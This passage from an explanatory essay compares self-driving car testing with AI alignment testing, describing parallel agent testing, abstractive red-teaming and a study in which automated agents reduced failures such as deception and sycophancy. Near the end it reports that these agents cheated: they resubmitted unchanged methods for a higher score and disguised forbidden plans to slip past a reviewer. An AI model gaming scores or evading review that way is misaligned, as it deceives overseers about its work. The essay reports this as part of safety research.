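Waymo also keeps changing its software, partly because the streets change. IEEE Spectrum describes a Cruise car that hit an articulated bus in March 2023 because its software assumed the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected correct lidar data. Retraining can fix that kind of fault, and the car's job stays the same. But a new generation of AI can do things the last one could not, so its developers have to test behaviour for which the old model gave no evidence.

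Models also improve unevenly from one generation to the next. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its production models since the Claude 4 series. But Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of the behaviours behind the incidents, and the company could not find a single root cause.

Each new generation of AI models adds work, because developers have to repeat much of their testing. It can also bring back common failures they had already dealt with, so the work does not move steadily from common cases to rare ones the way it does when engineers keep improving one car.

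### Tests on many copies

Alignment researchers can at least repeat a test quickly, because many copies of an agent can run at once. The runs in the Claude incidents each took between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work. By the 3/*F* rule, showing that a failure happens in fewer than one such run in a thousand takes 3,000 runs without that failure, or about 60,000 hours if each takes 20. A thousand copies working at once would finish in two and a half days, compared with nearly seven years for one agent.

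Carmakers also run simulations, but they have to imitate the pedestrians, the weather and the sensors. An AI developer can test the same model that customers will use, often in the same software, although the people and companies in the test are invented. Developers can also use copies of the model to search for rare failures before users encounter them. Anthropic has published a method called abstractive red-teaming, which looks for categories of request that reliably make a model act out of character. Finding a category is more useful than finding one bad request because a developer can train on many examples of it.

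Because an AI model is easy to copy, proving that its known failures are rare takes less total work. Testing many copies also reveals more of the rare failures before release, though it doesn't change the underlying mix of common and rare ones.

### Automated alignment research

AI can also do some of the alignment research itself, whereas no car could do research for its engineers. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that, with little human help, reduced failures such as sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A larger Anthropic study that followed in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (wording that gets a model to accept a harmful request).

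For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then applied the method to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test data. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, using the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

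share closed = (score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so agents could not succeed by improving only on the easy benchmarks. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

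For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly kept working in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while human researchers closed 20%. If the scores are read as failure rates, closing 85% of the gap is a gain of about 0.8 nines.

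The comparison with humans is looser than those two percentages suggest. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat the two figures as directly comparable. Their evidence that the search is cheap is stronger. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

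Another experiment bears on whether one training change can fix many cases. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It had to reduce all ten failures together because fixing one can worsen another. After about 60 hours, it had about 2,400 training examples that brought the early version of Opus to 65% on an alignment audit. The released version, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

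That is a small amount of data for so many kinds of failure, and it fits the earlier evidence that misaligned behaviours share causes. If this holds generally, alignment would take less work in total, and rare failures would not each need their own fix, because they would disappear along with the common ones. But the agent was trying to fix all ten failures, and the audit covered only those ten. A stronger test would train against nine and check whether the tenth also improved. In the main experiments, the improvements from training against a single benchmark did not generalise.

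The automated researchers also had alignment failures. Monitoring caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and in a few they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

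The main limit is that people had already identified all ten failures and built ways to measure them. The agents can't make progress on a failure without a benchmark. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast the next generation's failures from those of earlier ones, and automatically turning a few examples of a new failure into a test. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only over days of work, because each trial would take far longer than half an hour.

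Automation of this kind reduces the total work but increases the share that comes from rare and unknown cases. Suppose known failures make up 60% of the work and automation makes that part 20 times faster. The total falls to 43% of what it was, and unknown failures account for 93% of the remaining work.

The fault behind the PyPI attack was unknown until 2026. Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. It has since built such a test, so automated researchers could now work on the fault, but the company thinks its testing probably has other gaps.
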